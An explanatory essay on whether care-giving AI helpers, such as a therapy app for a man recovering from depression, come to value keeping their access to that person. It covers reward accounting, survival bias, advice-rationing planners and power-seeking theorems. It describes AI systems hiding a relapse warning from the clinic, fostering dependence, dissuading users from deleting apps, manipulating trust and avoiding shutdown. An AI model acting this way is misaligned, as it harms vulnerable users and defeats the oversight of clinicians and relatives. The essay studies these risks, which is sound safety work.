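# Care-giving AI agents that value keeping their access to the person they help

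## Care-giving AI and what access to a person means

A care-giving AI agent is an AI system that looks after some part of one person's welfare through repeated contact. Examples include companion apps, coaches, tutors, home carers and therapy chatbots, all called *helpers* here. A helper can do its work only while the person lets it. Researchers in AI safety have long argued that an agent with almost any goal has reason to secure whatever it needs to pursue that goal, and a helper needs access to the person. A helper rewarded in training for a person's welfare over months may therefore come to protect its own place in that person's life, even when a doctor or a sister would help the person more.

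Suppose a man leaves hospital after treatment for severe depression, and his clinic gives him a wellbeing assistant on his phone. They talk most evenings, and for five months he does well. Then, over two weeks, he starts sleeping only four hours a night, stops mentioning his sister and lets slip that he no longer takes his tablets. At the start he agreed that the assistant could message the clinic if it saw signs of relapse, but he has said more than once that he would delete the app the day it "reported" him. A message will probably bring a call from a nurse the next morning. He may also stop trusting the assistant, or the clinic might decide that he needs a human therapist instead. The assistant could send the message anyway, urge him to ring the clinic himself, or tell nobody and carry on with the evening talks as before.

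Silence can be the right choice. Human therapists also weigh keeping a confidence against raising an alarm, and a man who deletes the app and then sees no one may end up worse off than if he had kept talking to it. But it matters whether the assistant stays silent to keep the man from losing help or to protect its own future reward. Both motives can lead to the same choices for months before they suddenly conflict.

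### The vocabulary

*Access* means whatever lets the helper keep affecting the person. It has several parts: the role (the clinic has given the assistant this job), permission (the man's consent to messages and sleep tracking), contact (the evening talks), information (what he tells it) and his willingness to listen. Each can fail separately. For example, if he keeps using the app but stops telling it the truth, the assistant still has its role and contact but loses the information.

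*Rapport* is the trust and goodwill the man feels towards the assistant. Information and willingness to listen both depend on it, so the assistant can protect its access by never saying anything he would rather not hear. *Dependence* means that he copes worse without the assistant than he did before, or has fewer other people to turn to. It also secures access, because he is less likely to leave if he has nobody else to turn to.

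*Escalation* means bringing in another person or service, such as a clinician, a relative or an emergency line. A *handoff* is an escalation after which someone else takes over the helper's role. If the nurse calls and the evening talks continue, the assistant has escalated and kept its access. It loses its role in a handoff, such as when the clinic moves the man to a human therapist and withdraws the app.

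The remaining terms come from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical score and shifts towards whatever scores well. Brian Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, likens it to treating the world as a video game. The score is the *reward*. The *policy* is the rule, learned or computed, by which the agent chooses an action in each situation. Since an action today can change the scores of next month, the agent's target is usually a sum over time:

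r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now and r₁ the reward one step later. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces a reward's weight with each step of delay. If a step is a week, γ = 0.5 leaves a reward four weeks away with a sixteenth of its weight, so a helper with that setting has little to gain from still being around months later. With γ = 0.99, a reward a year away keeps about 59 per cent of its weight. A *long-term welfare reward* is a training signal based on how the person fares over weeks or months, rather than how they rate one reply. A designer who chooses such a signal also needs a γ close to 1, because otherwise the later months would hardly count.

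Something has *instrumental value* to an agent if it is useful only as a means to something else, as a bus ticket is. *Access value* is the future reward a helper expects to lose if its access ends. "Expects" here refers to a forecast and implies no feeling. An outside observer can also calculate access value for a system that makes no forecasts, which is one reason people easily confuse quite different kinds of behaviour.

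### Four causes of one message

If the assistant writes to the man, "Let's keep this between the two of us for now," at least four processes could have produced the message.

One is planning, where the system has, in some form, a forecast that messaging the clinic makes a handoff likely, that a handoff would end its reward, and that staying silent therefore earns more reward in total. It chooses to stay silent because of that forecast.

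Training can also leave a model with a habit of keeping people talking. If replies that did this scored well, training made them more frequent, and the model now produces them without predicting what will follow. Christian recalls a soccer-playing system from the 1990s whose makers gave it a fraction of a goal for taking possession of the ball. It learned to go up to the ball and vibrate its paddle, "taking possession" many times a second. The system could have learned this without planning to exploit the reward.

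Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, describe a social version of the same fault, which they call social reward hacking. A system uses social cues to shift what a user wants or perceives, and so gains short-term reward (a longer conversation, a better rating) while harming the user's long-term well-being. They suspect it may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because people can at least recognise an outside attacker and defend against one. They argue from examples and report no experiment of their own. Their definition also covers only short-term reward. A reward based on long-term welfare is much closer to what the designers want, and it is an open question whether a system trained on it would still cling to its access to the user.

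A model could try to keep the man by imitating people, even if it was never rewarded for keeping him. A language model learns to write by predicting text that people wrote, and people have written a great deal about jealous lovers and friends who cannot let go. Developers can prompt or fine-tune such a model to hold a steady persona, as Kirk and colleagues note. A model playing a devoted companion may ask for secrecy because that is what such a character would say next.

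The last cause is an instruction. A company can put text before every conversation that tells the model to discourage cancellations or to keep problems inside the app, and the model follows it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to social media platforms that compete for attention, and they warn of "dark AI", systems that firms deliberately design to exploit social cues.

Only planning fits the instrumental claim in the strict sense, because only then does the behaviour depend on access being a means to later reward. A habit can produce the same result without any plan. The man may suffer equally from either, but they respond differently to changed conditions. If the clinic promised to keep the assistant on no matter what it reported, a planner that believed the promise and was secretive only to protect its role would have no more reason for secrecy, while a habit would probably persist. Clinging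 that comes from an instruction may stop as soon as the company rewrites the instruction, but a rewrite would do much less to change a pattern learned over thousands of training episodes.

Clinging is therefore weak evidence for or against the instrumental claim until someone has worked out which cause produced it. Kirk and colleagues cite an account of chatbots on Replika, a companion app, dissuading users from deleting the app. Any of the four causes, alone or combined, could explain that behavior, and because Replika is a commercial product, the company's design choices are an obvious candidate. Withheld warnings and resistance to replacement also need to be traced to a cause before they can be used to assess the claim.

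Simple misjudgement can also look like clinging. In *The cognitive science of caregiving*, a symposium summary by Gopnik, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), the psychologists Reut Shachnai and Julia Leonard report on more than 400 US parents of preschool children. They modelled how parents decide whether to take over a task by weighing what they believe the child can do and what they think the child gains by trying alone. Parents were often wrong about both and stepped in when they didn't need to. A helper that underrates the man's ability to manage would stay too long for the same reason, even if it placed no value on keeping its access to him.

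### Two pictures of care

What counts as staying too long depends on what care is for, and people have proposed two answers. The better known comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who received a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work behind today's neural networks. At a Las Vegas conference in August 2025, he predicted that capable agents will quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, according to Rogelberg (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*. This is the general form of the instrumental argument. Hinton proposes building in "maternal instincts", because a mother and her baby are the only case he knows in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He wants AI mothers instead of AI assistants, and Fox Business, in *'Godfather of AI' warns machines could soon outthink humans*, quotes his reason: "An assistant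 is someone you can fire. You can't fire your mother, thankfully."

Hinton also expects the care to last. In an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he argued that most mothers would never switch off their maternal instinct even if they could, because they know the child would suffer, and that an AI able to rewrite its own code would keep its care for the same reason. So far this is more a proposal than a research programme. When asked in November 2025 whether work on it had begun, Hinton answered "Not really". Balogh (2026) quotes this reply in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* and then builds a small finite-world model of learned care.

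Hinton has in mind superintelligent systems that might wipe out humanity, not an app on a convalescent's phone, but his remark about firing bears directly on access. If nobody can dismiss the helper, it loses one motive for hiding the relapse from the clinic. However, the man can no longer get rid of it if its care is poor. A guaranteed role also does not guarantee access. Grown children cannot fire their mothers, but some of them stop calling, and the helper could still lose contact, information and the man's willingness to listen.

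Ranking care above self-preservation, as Hinton proposes, does not solve the problem either. If a helper puts the man's welfare above everything and predicts that he will do worse without it, its care for him gives it a reason to protect its access to him. It has that reason even if the prediction is wrong.

The other picture comes from Christian and from Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley. Gopnik, Levi and Ugolnik (2025), in *Introduction: The Social Science of Caregiving*, describe care as a relation between unequals in which the stronger party gives resources to the weaker because the weaker lacks them. Relations of power are also unequal, but in them the weaker party serves the stronger. Carers may aim to promote a person's objective good, to serve what the person sees as their own interests, or to give them the means to reach their goals themselves. Gopnik has emphasized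 the last aim most. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas* (2023), she writes that the morality of being a parent lies in turning a creature that cannot make its own decisions into one that can. She applies the same point to teachers and therapists, who must balance guidance against autonomy.

Christian goes further and holds that true care must empower people "also to no longer need care". The relationship may be good in itself, he writes, "but it is not an end in itself". He warns with the example of Ray Bradbury's story "The Veldt", in which an automated house cooks, bathes and sings for a family. A psychologist tells the parents that the house has replaced them in their children's affections, and the children rebel when the father plans to switch it off for a while. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, extends this argument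 beyond lost skills. He thinks the deeper danger of such machines is that people gradually lose their own capacity to care about things and about each other.

Christian says carers sometimes have to refuse a request for the person's own good, and the man's wish that nobody tell the clinic is one they may have to refuse. But a helper that protects its access to him could use the same justification to keep him from leaving.

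Christian's and Hinton's pictures are closer than Hinton's line about firing suggests. One of Hinton's slides at a Toronto conference in 2026 described AI mothers as wanting people "to realize their full but rather limited potential", as BetaKit reports in *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. But Christian's carer works towards no longer being needed, while Hinton's mother keeps her position for life.

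Max Kleiman-Weiner, a cognitive scientist at the University of Washington, has turned the second picture into a formal aim. His model, which he outlines in the symposium summary by Gopnik and colleagues, has two periods. The carer and learner act together in the first, and the learner acts alone in the second. Good care means acting in the first period to maximise the learner's expected utility (a numerical measure of how well things go for the learner) in the second. By this measure, doing everything for the learner is poor care, while letting the learner practise at some manageable risk can be good care.

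An assistant with that aim has much less to lose by sending the message to the clinic. It might forfeit the evening talks, but those mattered to it only for their lasting effect on the man, and a nurse or a therapist may have a greater one. The incentive to keep access could return if the assistant had a say in when the first period ends, since one more month of preparation nearly always looks useful.

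Kleiman-Weiner (2024) concedes in *Computational Principles of Caregiving* that nobody can optimise this quantity directly, so a carer has to work through substitutes such as reducing risks and making exploration safe. He adds that in elderly care the emphasis moves from building capacity to preserving it, and Christian likewise exempts hospice care from the full demand for independence. A woman with advancing dementia will not outgrow her need for help, so the fact that an AI is still with her after four years isn't evidence that it is clinging to her. Whether her relatives and nurses are still involved in her care is better evidence.

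## How a goal of welfare gives access a value

An agent whose only goal is a person's welfare can still come to value its access to that person, as a short calculation shows. The numbers in this model are made up for illustration, and only their relative sizes matter.

Take the man with the wellbeing assistant again. Suppose the assistant makes each week of his life 1 unit better than it would be with no help at all, and let γ be 0.95 a week, so that a reward loses half its weight in a little over thirteen weeks. If the assistant stays indefinitely, the discounted sum is

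1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … = 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20

A specialist, such as a human therapist experienced with relapse, could take him on and would add 1.2 units a week, worth 1.2 × 20 = 24. If the assistant's reward keeps tracking the man's welfare after the handoff, handing him over is worth 4 more than staying. If the reward stops when contact ends, the handoff is worth 0, which is 20 less than staying. The second arrangement is easy to build by accident, since a weekly mood questionnaire inside the app stops arriving when the man deletes the app.

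A product description could truthfully say that both assistants maximise long-term welfare. But the first would hand over to anyone who adds more than 1 unit a week, whatever the value of γ, and the second would refuse a therapist who did ten times as much good.

The assistant also has to estimate what the therapist would add. Suppose its reward counts the man's life after the handoff, but it estimates that the therapist would add only 0.9 units a week. It then values the handoff at 18 units and stays, expecting this to leave the man 2 units better off when it actually leaves him 4 worse off. The parents in Shachnai and Leonard's study made the same mistake. Correct accounting doesn't rule this mistake out, but bad accounting makes it more likely. An assistant that receives no data about people after a handoff may have thousands of weeks of evidence on its own effect and none on the therapist's,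 so it cannot learn that they do better elsewhere.

Some reasons for staying remain valid when the accounting is correct. If the therapist has a waiting list and the man would have no help in the meantime, a three-week wait lowers the 24 to 20.6, and a four-week wait lowers it to 19.5, which is less than staying is worth. But the assistant could carry on until the therapist has a place, so a waiting list justifies only a delay.

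### The price of a warning

Messaging the clinic might end the assistant's role, whereas a handoff certainly would. Suppose the message is worth 2 units to the man now but has a 15 per cent chance of making him delete the app. He has already had this week's help, so the loss would start next week and come to 0.95 × 20 = 19 units. The expected loss is 0.15 × 19 = 2.85 units, which is more than the 2 units gained, so not sending the message has the higher expected value.

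This assumes that nobody helps the man after he leaves. Suppose others, say his sister and a nurse, would take over and provide help worth 0.9 a week. He then loses only 0.1 a week by leaving, or 1.9 in all, and the expected loss falls to 0.285. Warning him is now clearly better, and would be better even if he were certain to leave. Even replacement help worth 0.3 a week would be enough to make warning him the better choice. With these numbers, silence is right only if the man could get almost no help besides the assistant's.

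| If the man leaves | Expected loss to him | Expected loss in the helper's reward | The helper's choice | Better choice for him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody helps him | 2.85 | 2.85 | Silence | Silence |
| Someone worth 0.9 a week takes over, and the reward counts it | 0.285 | 0.285 | Warning | Warning |
| Someone worth 0.9 a week takes over, but the reward has stopped | 0.285 | 2.85 | Silence | Warning |

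An observer who saw only the conversations could not tell the first case from the third, even though silence helps the man in one and harms him in the other. The cases differ in his sister's situation and in the reward records, which the chat does not show.

The expected loss also depends on the discount factor γ. With no replacement, it is 0.15 × γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds 2 only when γ is above about 0.93 and reaches 14.85 at γ = 0.99. A long-term welfare reward needs a high γ, which also increases how much reward the agent expects to lose if it loses the person.

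The threshold arises because the example sets a one-off benefit against a lasting loss, so the long horizon is only partly to blame. If the warning permanently improved the man's life by 0.2 a week, it would be worth 4 at γ = 0.95 and would beat silence at any discount factor. Catching a relapse early probably has such lasting benefits. The danger is greatest for a helper that forecasts the effects of lost contact over years but counts only a warning's effects this week.

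Silence is also risky, because a man who discovers that his assistant saw the relapse coming and told nobody may delete it. At γ = 0.95, silence is the better choice only if the risk of losing access is more than 10.5 percentage points (2 divided by 19) higher when the assistant speaks up than when it stays silent.

Designers of health apps already make this comparison on purpose. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the learning algorithm for Oralytics, a phone app that encourages people to brush their teeth. Twice a day, the algorithm decides whether to send a message. The designers think a message can help the next brushing session but not harm it, while too many may annoy people or make them start ignoring the messages, so that later ones stop working. In principle, the algorithm should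 send a message only if the immediate gain is larger than the loss in future value, which is the same comparison as the earlier one between 2 and 2.85.

Oralytics uses a bandit algorithm, a simple kind of learner that optimises only the immediate reward. Trella and colleagues chose it because they had little data per user and needed something that would run reliably through a clinical trial of about 72 people. To account for later effects, they added a penalty to the reward by hand. The reward is brushing quality (seconds of brushing minus seconds of pressing too hard, capped at 180) minus this penalty. The penalty applies when the app sends a message to someone who has recently received messages at more than about 80 per cent of the possible times, or at more than about half of them if that person already brushes well. They call it a "crude proxy" for the delayed effect of messages.

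Here a care-giving system protects one form of access, the person's willingness to listen. This is hard to object to, because anyone can see the penalty in the formula, the algorithm itself makes no forecasts, and an unsent reminder risks only one poor brushing session. The case shows that competent designers consider access worth protecting in a working health product, but not that a system given only the welfare goal would arrive at the same penalty on its own.

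### Endings that score zero

The accounting error in the handoff example resembles a well-studied problem in reinforcement learning called survival bias. Researchers usually divide a task into episodes, each a single run from start to finish. In the standard notation, an episode ends in an *absorbing state*, which the agent can never leave and which gives zero reward forever. If the steps before it give positive reward, the agent gets more reward by delaying the end of the episode.

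In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found that a family of imitation-learning methods can reward an agent for prolonging an episode. In these methods, one program learns to tell an expert's moves from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for moves that pass as the expert's. In one common version this reward can never fall below zero, so continuing never lowers the agent's total.

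In the smallest example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert goes from a start to a halfway point and then to a goal. The agent can instead reach the halfway point, step back to the start and come forward again to the goal. The step back earns almost nothing, because the expert never does it, but it lets the agent collect the reward for the first step twice. With γ = 0.99 and the rewards they derive (about 0.3 for the first step and 0.477 for the last), the expert's route earns roughly 0.77 and the detour 1.06. The direct route would earn more only if the reward for the first step were less than about 0.01. Similarly, a coaching agent that earns reward for each improvement, and loses none for setbacks, would earn more from a client who slips back and recovers than from one who gets well and leaves.

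The bias is strong enough to train an agent by itself. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the judging program so that it gave every move the same score, which removed all information about the expert. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score, just from being rewarded for continuing. Staying upright is also what people want from Hopper. The same reward failed completely on two tasks in which a simulated robot arm had to finish as quickly as possible, even with 600 human demonstrations. The agent learned both tasks once the researchers had the system also learn a reward for the absorbing state, instead of assuming it was zero.

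For the wellbeing assistant, "the man is with the therapist" is an absorbing state, since the assistant never acts again. That state's true value to the man is 1.2 a week, but a careless designer leaves its assigned value at 0.

If the reward falls to zero when access ends, it also matters where the welfare scale starts. Suppose the clinic rewards the assistant with the man's weekly wellbeing score out of 10, which is 6 with the assistant's help and would be 5 without it. The assistant still adds only 1 point a week, but if the reward stops when he leaves, it loses all 6. Access then looks six times as valuable as it is, and the expected loss from the warning rises from 2.85 to 17.1. If the clinic kept recording his score after he left, the 5 points he would have without the assistant would cancel out.

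The bias can also favor ending contact. If the clinic scores symptoms instead, say minus 4 for a bad week, then an ending scored at zero is an improvement. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes this as termination bias, in which an agent whose rewards are always negative tends to end the episode as soon as it can. An assistant with that reward would gain by driving off its sickest patients. A care-giving agent that wrongly scores endings as zero may therefore cling to people or abandon them, depending on whether its designers wrote the reward in terms of health or illness.

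Reinforcement learning software distinguishes endings that belong to the task, such as a robot falling over, from cut-offs that a researcher imposes to keep training runs short. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) explains why this matters. An agent could have received more reward after a cut-off but not after a real ending, and if it treats the two alike, it learns to ignore rewards beyond the limit. In the paper's grid world, with one goal worth 50, another worth 20 and a cut-off after three moves, an ordinary agent always headed for the nearer goal. When the agent's own estimate of the future rewards it would have received was added at each cut-off, it always headed for the goal worth 50. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as standard practice to count no future value after a true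 ending but to keep counting it after a time limit.

The programmer therefore has to decide whether to mark a handoff as a true ending or a cut-off. It fits neither very well, because the assistant has finished but the man's life goes on. If the programmer marks it as a true ending, the handoff is worth 0 to the assistant. If the programmer marks it as a cut-off, it is worth about 20, the value of continuing as before. The assistant then loses nothing by handing over, but it gets no credit for the extra 4 that the therapist brings. To reach 24, the reward has to include how the man fares with the therapist.

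Pardo and colleagues also studied tasks with a real deadline. In one toy problem, the agent can jump once for a reward of 1, but it lands in a trap where it loses 1 at every later step. An agent that knows how much time remains can learn to wait until the last moment and then jump. The warning has the same structure if the clinic runs the app as a fixed programme and counts nothing after its last day. The assistant stays silent while 24 or more weeks remain, because the expected loss is above 2, and warns once 23 or fewer remain. It would therefore become franker near the end of the programme for reasons unrelated to how serious the man's symptoms were.

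A person can also end an episode by stepping in. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, study robots whose supervisor has only an emergency stop. In one simulation, the supervisor stops a landing craft whenever it comes down too fast near the ground. An existing method that trains the agent purely to avoid such stops produced a craft that was no longer stopped because it never went near the ground, so it never landed. That training explicitly aimed at avoidance, so the result is no evidence that a welfare goal leads to it. But it shows a way to keep access without lying or refusing. For example, an assistant whose users leave whenever it mentions their medication could learn to avoid the subject.

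None of these experiments involved caring for a person. They show that counting everything after the end of an episode as zero changes what trained agents do, sometimes drastically, and that experienced researchers overlooked this in widely used methods. Finding out whether a company had made the same mistake when training a helper on months of welfare data would require that company's records, and nobody has published such a case.

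### A planner that rations its advice

The 15 per cent in the weekly model is an assumption. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, built a more detailed model that includes the reasons people stop listening, so the system can plan around them. They had in mind cases like a car that warns of a collision every time the driver parks in his own garage, until he ignores all its warnings.

In Steyvers and Mayer's model, a person makes a series of decisions, each right or wrong. Without help, the person is always right in familiar situations and right 30 per cent of the time in unfamiliar ones. Before each decision, the AI either gives advice, which is always correct, or keeps quiet. The person follows advice with probability θ, which they call engagement, and otherwise decides alone. Advice in an unfamiliar situation therefore leads to a right decision with probability 0.3 + 0.7θ.

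After each decision engagement changes, at a speed set by a number η (0.3 in the main simulation). The rule depends on what the person would have done alone:

| Advice | Decision the person would have made alone | Engagement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Given | Right | θ(1 − η) |
| Given | Wrong | θ + (1 − θ)η |
| Withheld | Right | θ, unchanged |
| Withheld | Wrong | θ + (1 − θ)η |

Redundant advice therefore makes later advice less effective. Five needless alerts in a row, each cutting engagement by 30 per cent, lower it from 1 to 0.17. If an unfamiliar situation comes next, the person gets it right 42 per cent of the time with advice, whereas a fully engaged person would always get it right.

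The AI earns 1 for each correct human decision and 0 for each wrong one, with a discount factor of γ = 0.95. Engagement is not part of the reward, and the AI cannot observe it. The AI sees only whether the situation is familiar and whether the person decided correctly, and it has to infer the rest. Problems of this form are called *partially observable Markov decision processes*, or POMDPs. Steyvers and Mayer solve theirs approximately by searching ahead. For each possible action, the program simulates what might follow, updates its estimate of the person's engagement and adds up the discounted rewards. It then picks the action with the highest total. This is planning in the strict sense, and the AI values access only for the correct decisions that access will later make possible.

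In one illustrative run of 100 decisions, with the situation switching between familiar and unfamiliar every 20, people guided by the planner were right 91 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent with constant advice and 77 per cent with no advice. The planner gave no advice in familiar situations, so people were still listening when unfamiliar ones came. In the wider comparison, with the same default settings but random switches, the figures were 86.6, 83.6 and 65.1 per cent, so the planner's advantage over constant advice was three points instead of six. The advantage was largest, again about six points, when engagement changed slowly (η = 0.1) and a bored user took a long time to win back.

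At the default settings, people never make mistakes in familiar situations, so withholding advice there causes no errors. Steyvers and Mayer also tried a version in which people are right only 90 per cent of the time in those situations, so advice could prevent one error in every ten familiar decisions. The best policy still advised on only half of all decisions. They report how often it advised but not when, though half of the decisions are familiar ones, so it presumably withheld advice in those. It appears to accept some errors now so that people will listen to its advice later. Overall, 82.5 per cent of decisions were correct, compared with 80.6 per cent under constant advice. When people were right only 80 per cent of the time in familiar situations, the planner advised on every decision.

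At full engagement, an alert in a familiar situation saves 0.1 of a correct decision on average, but it also lowers engagement by an average of 0.27, because it has a nine in ten chance of lowering it by 0.3. Each unit of engagement is worth 0.7 of a correct decision whenever an unfamiliar situation arises. If familiar situations produce twice as many errors, an alert saves twice as much and lowers engagement slightly less, so alerting the person becomes the better choice.

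Most of this is benign, because the planner serves the person's own success, deceives nobody, and withholds advice mainly where people don't need it. A driver who understood the policy would probably choose it. Steyvers and Mayer see a parallel with the off-switch problem, which is how to design an AI that lets people deactivate it. In both cases the system restrains itself to get a better long-term result. The parallel is limited, since an AI that accepts deactivation leaves that decision to the person, while this planner chooses its actions so that the person will not want to deactivate it.

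The same calculation becomes worrying when the assumptions change. The model gives every error the same penalty, so a missed relapse would count no more than a scraped bumper. It also assumes that nobody else can give advice, so the planner is always in the first row of the table of warnings, where silence is easiest to justify. Under the update rule, a mistake raises engagement by the same amount whether or not the AI gave advice beforehand, although real people may well blame an adviser that saw the mistake coming and kept quiet. Redundant advice lowers engagement, so under this rule silence is always at least as good for engagement as speaking.

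### What people do when advice annoys them

Steyvers and Mayer used no data from human subjects and left the testing of their assumptions to later work. Mayer and Steyvers have since done some of that testing in *A Cognitive Framework for Strategic AI Communication*, where 198 people watched moving grids and judged which column produced the most black squares, with the help of an intentionally annoying assistant. Its advice was right 80 per cent of the time, and its pop-ups made people wait six seconds before they could answer. The more pop-ups people had seen recently, the more likely they were to switch the assistant off. They were more likely to switch it back on when the task was hard. Many of them had good reason to switch it off, because the groups with AI help gave fewer correct answers per minute than the group without it.

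In a later experiment, reported in *Please Don't Turn Me Off*, Mayer (2026) again let people switch the advice off and on whenever they liked. Advice that seemed irrelevant could lead them to switch it off, and they were slow to switch it back on even when it would clearly have helped. The weekly model assumes that the man leaves for good. If he came back after ten weeks, the expected loss from the warning would be about 1.1 instead of 2.85, and the assistant should send it. A slower return makes access more valuable to keep and strengthens the case for silence. Mayer is building these findings into a planner that can take account of how to avoid being switched off. However, a man recovering from depression may leave or return for quite different reasons than people in an experiment.

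Whether withholding advice makes people more likely to accept later advice seems to depend on the person. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions with AI advice. For one group, the AI withheld its advice on two of the first six decisions, picked at random. For the other, it always advised. On the last two decisions, both groups received the same kind of advice, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option. Among the 30 per cent who rated their own financial skill highest, acceptance was 53.3 per cent when the AI had earlier withheld advice and 38.2 per cent when it had not. Among everyone else, the figures were 68.1 and 73.4 per cent. The second difference could be due to chance, but the effect of withholding advice differed by a statistically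 significant amount between those who rated their skill highest and everyone else.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the gain to reduced mental effort, since confident people find it tiring to keep weighing advice against their own opinion. People who lack confidence get no such relief and may experience silence as the loss of something they relied on. If this carries over to care, rationing advice would work best on people who think they hardly need a helper and could backfire with a frightened patient. However, the experiment took about fifteen minutes, and the researchers had told participants beforehand that the AI would advise only when it judged its input beneficial. Nobody has shown that withholding advice without telling people has the same effect.

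### Trust as a means, in both directions

A planner that values trust only as a means should also be willing to give it up. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) tested a robot that clears a table with a person, who can step in at any time and move an object instead. The robot earns 1 point for a plastic bottle, 2 for a can of fish and 3 for a wine glass, but nothing for trust. A short-sighted planner went for the glass first, and people who didn't yet trust the robot stopped it. A far-sighted planner moved the bottles first and took the glass once its estimate of the person's trust was high enough. In experiments with 201 people online and 20 with a real robot, people intervened significantly less often with the far-sighted planner.

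Chen and colleagues then considered a robot that was likely to drop the glass, with a penalty of 9 points. If the person trusted the robot too much, the best plan was now to fail with the bottles on purpose, so that the person would step in before the robot reached for the glass. The researchers did not program this strategy. It followed from the same reward and a model of how trust changes, which they had fitted to data from 222 people. The planner lowered the person's trust as soon as less trust served the task better, which a system that valued trust for its own sake would not do. Still, a person might reasonably object to a robot failing on purpose, even when that saves the glass.

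How such a planner treats trust also depends on how it assumes people act when they distrust it. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that scouts buildings for threats and advises a human partner whether to put on heavy protective gear. In one version, a distrustful partner reliably did the opposite of what the robot recommended, so when trust was low the robot had reason to give bad advice to get the partner to do what it wanted. In the other version, a distrustful partner ignored the robot and decided alone. The robot then stopped manipulating its partner, although it still preferred to be trusted.

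That preference depended on the robot having the better information. When Guo and colleagues reversed this, so that the robot planned on the assumption that its partner's information was more accurate, the robot did better if the partner distrusted it and used his own judgement. The result is the same in the weekly model for a helper that rates the therapist at 1.2 and itself at 1, as long as the helper's reward still includes how the man is doing after he leaves.

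## What general results on instrumental goals prove about helpers

In the weekly model, the value of access depends on one goal and one set of numbers. Researchers have also tried to prove that agents with almost any goal would want certain things, but their arguments don't show that a designer can expect a helper to protect its access to the person without knowing anything about the helper's reward. Two narrower results, about causal diagrams and off switches, are more useful for judging a particular helper.

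### Useful to have, worth pursuing

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that even a robot indifferent to its own existence has reason to preserve itself, because it cannot finish its task once it is gone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) repeats Stuart Russell's short version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in 2012. He wrote that some things raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

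Access to one person is not on Bostrom's list, but the same reasoning covers it, since the assistant cannot help the man sleep if he has deleted the app. The assistant can survive without access to him, though, because the software keeps running on other people's phones after he leaves. An argument about survival alone therefore does not show that it has a reason to keep him as a user.

Bostrom infers that agents are likely to pursue something from the claim that it would help them achieve their goals. Philosophers have since separated these two claims. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one because the wealth isn't worth the time it would take. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) says that he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if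 he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. In the weekly model, too, the assistant can value access without acting to keep it. When someone else would take over the man's care and the reward counts that care, access is still worth something to the assistant, but it sends the warning anyway.

The value of access also depends on what it is compared with. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's inference needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and that no existing account supports the alarming conclusions. This matters in practice for the assistant, whose access adds 1 unit a week to the man's life compared with no help at all but takes away 0.2 compared with the therapist.

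### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) stated the broad claim mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves between states, collects the reward in each one and always follows the best possible policy. They define power as how much reward the agent could collect from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state for ever can expect 0.5 per step, while one that can choose which of two states to settle in can expect about 0.67, the average of the better of two random draws.

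Their theorems assume a symmetry in which the options open after one action include a copy of the options open after another, with some states swapped. Swapping the rewards in the same way then turns any reward function that favours the smaller set of options into one that favours the larger set. So among all the ways to assign a given set of rewards to the states, at least half of those that favour one of the two actions favour the one that keeps more options open. Turner and colleagues use "most" reward functions in this sense.

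Suppose an assistant helps a man who can end up talking to it every evening, talking to it once a week, or leaving. The assistant can steer between the two ways of staying, but it has no more choices once he leaves. Three different rewards can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Leaving gets the highest reward in two of them, and some form of staying gets it in the other four. With ten ways of staying, leaving would get the highest reward in only one case in eleven.

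Turner and colleagues conclude by similar reasoning that very patient agents (γ close to 1) tend to avoid shutdown, because models usually represent shutdown as a single state with no exit. In their Pac-Man example, a player caught by the ghosts stays on one "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of lasting outcomes. Staying alive is therefore best under most reward functions, including many that are very different from the game's own score.

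But designers don't choose a helper's rewards by shuffling them. Suppose life with the therapist is worth 1.2 a week to the man, evening talks 1 and weekly talks 0.6. Four of the six shuffles favour staying, but the actual rewards favour leaving. If the programmer replaces the 1.2 with 0 because the reward stops at the handoff, the rewards then favour staying. Counting shuffles shows only what a random designer would probably have produced, and anyone who knows the actual rewards can compare them directly. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

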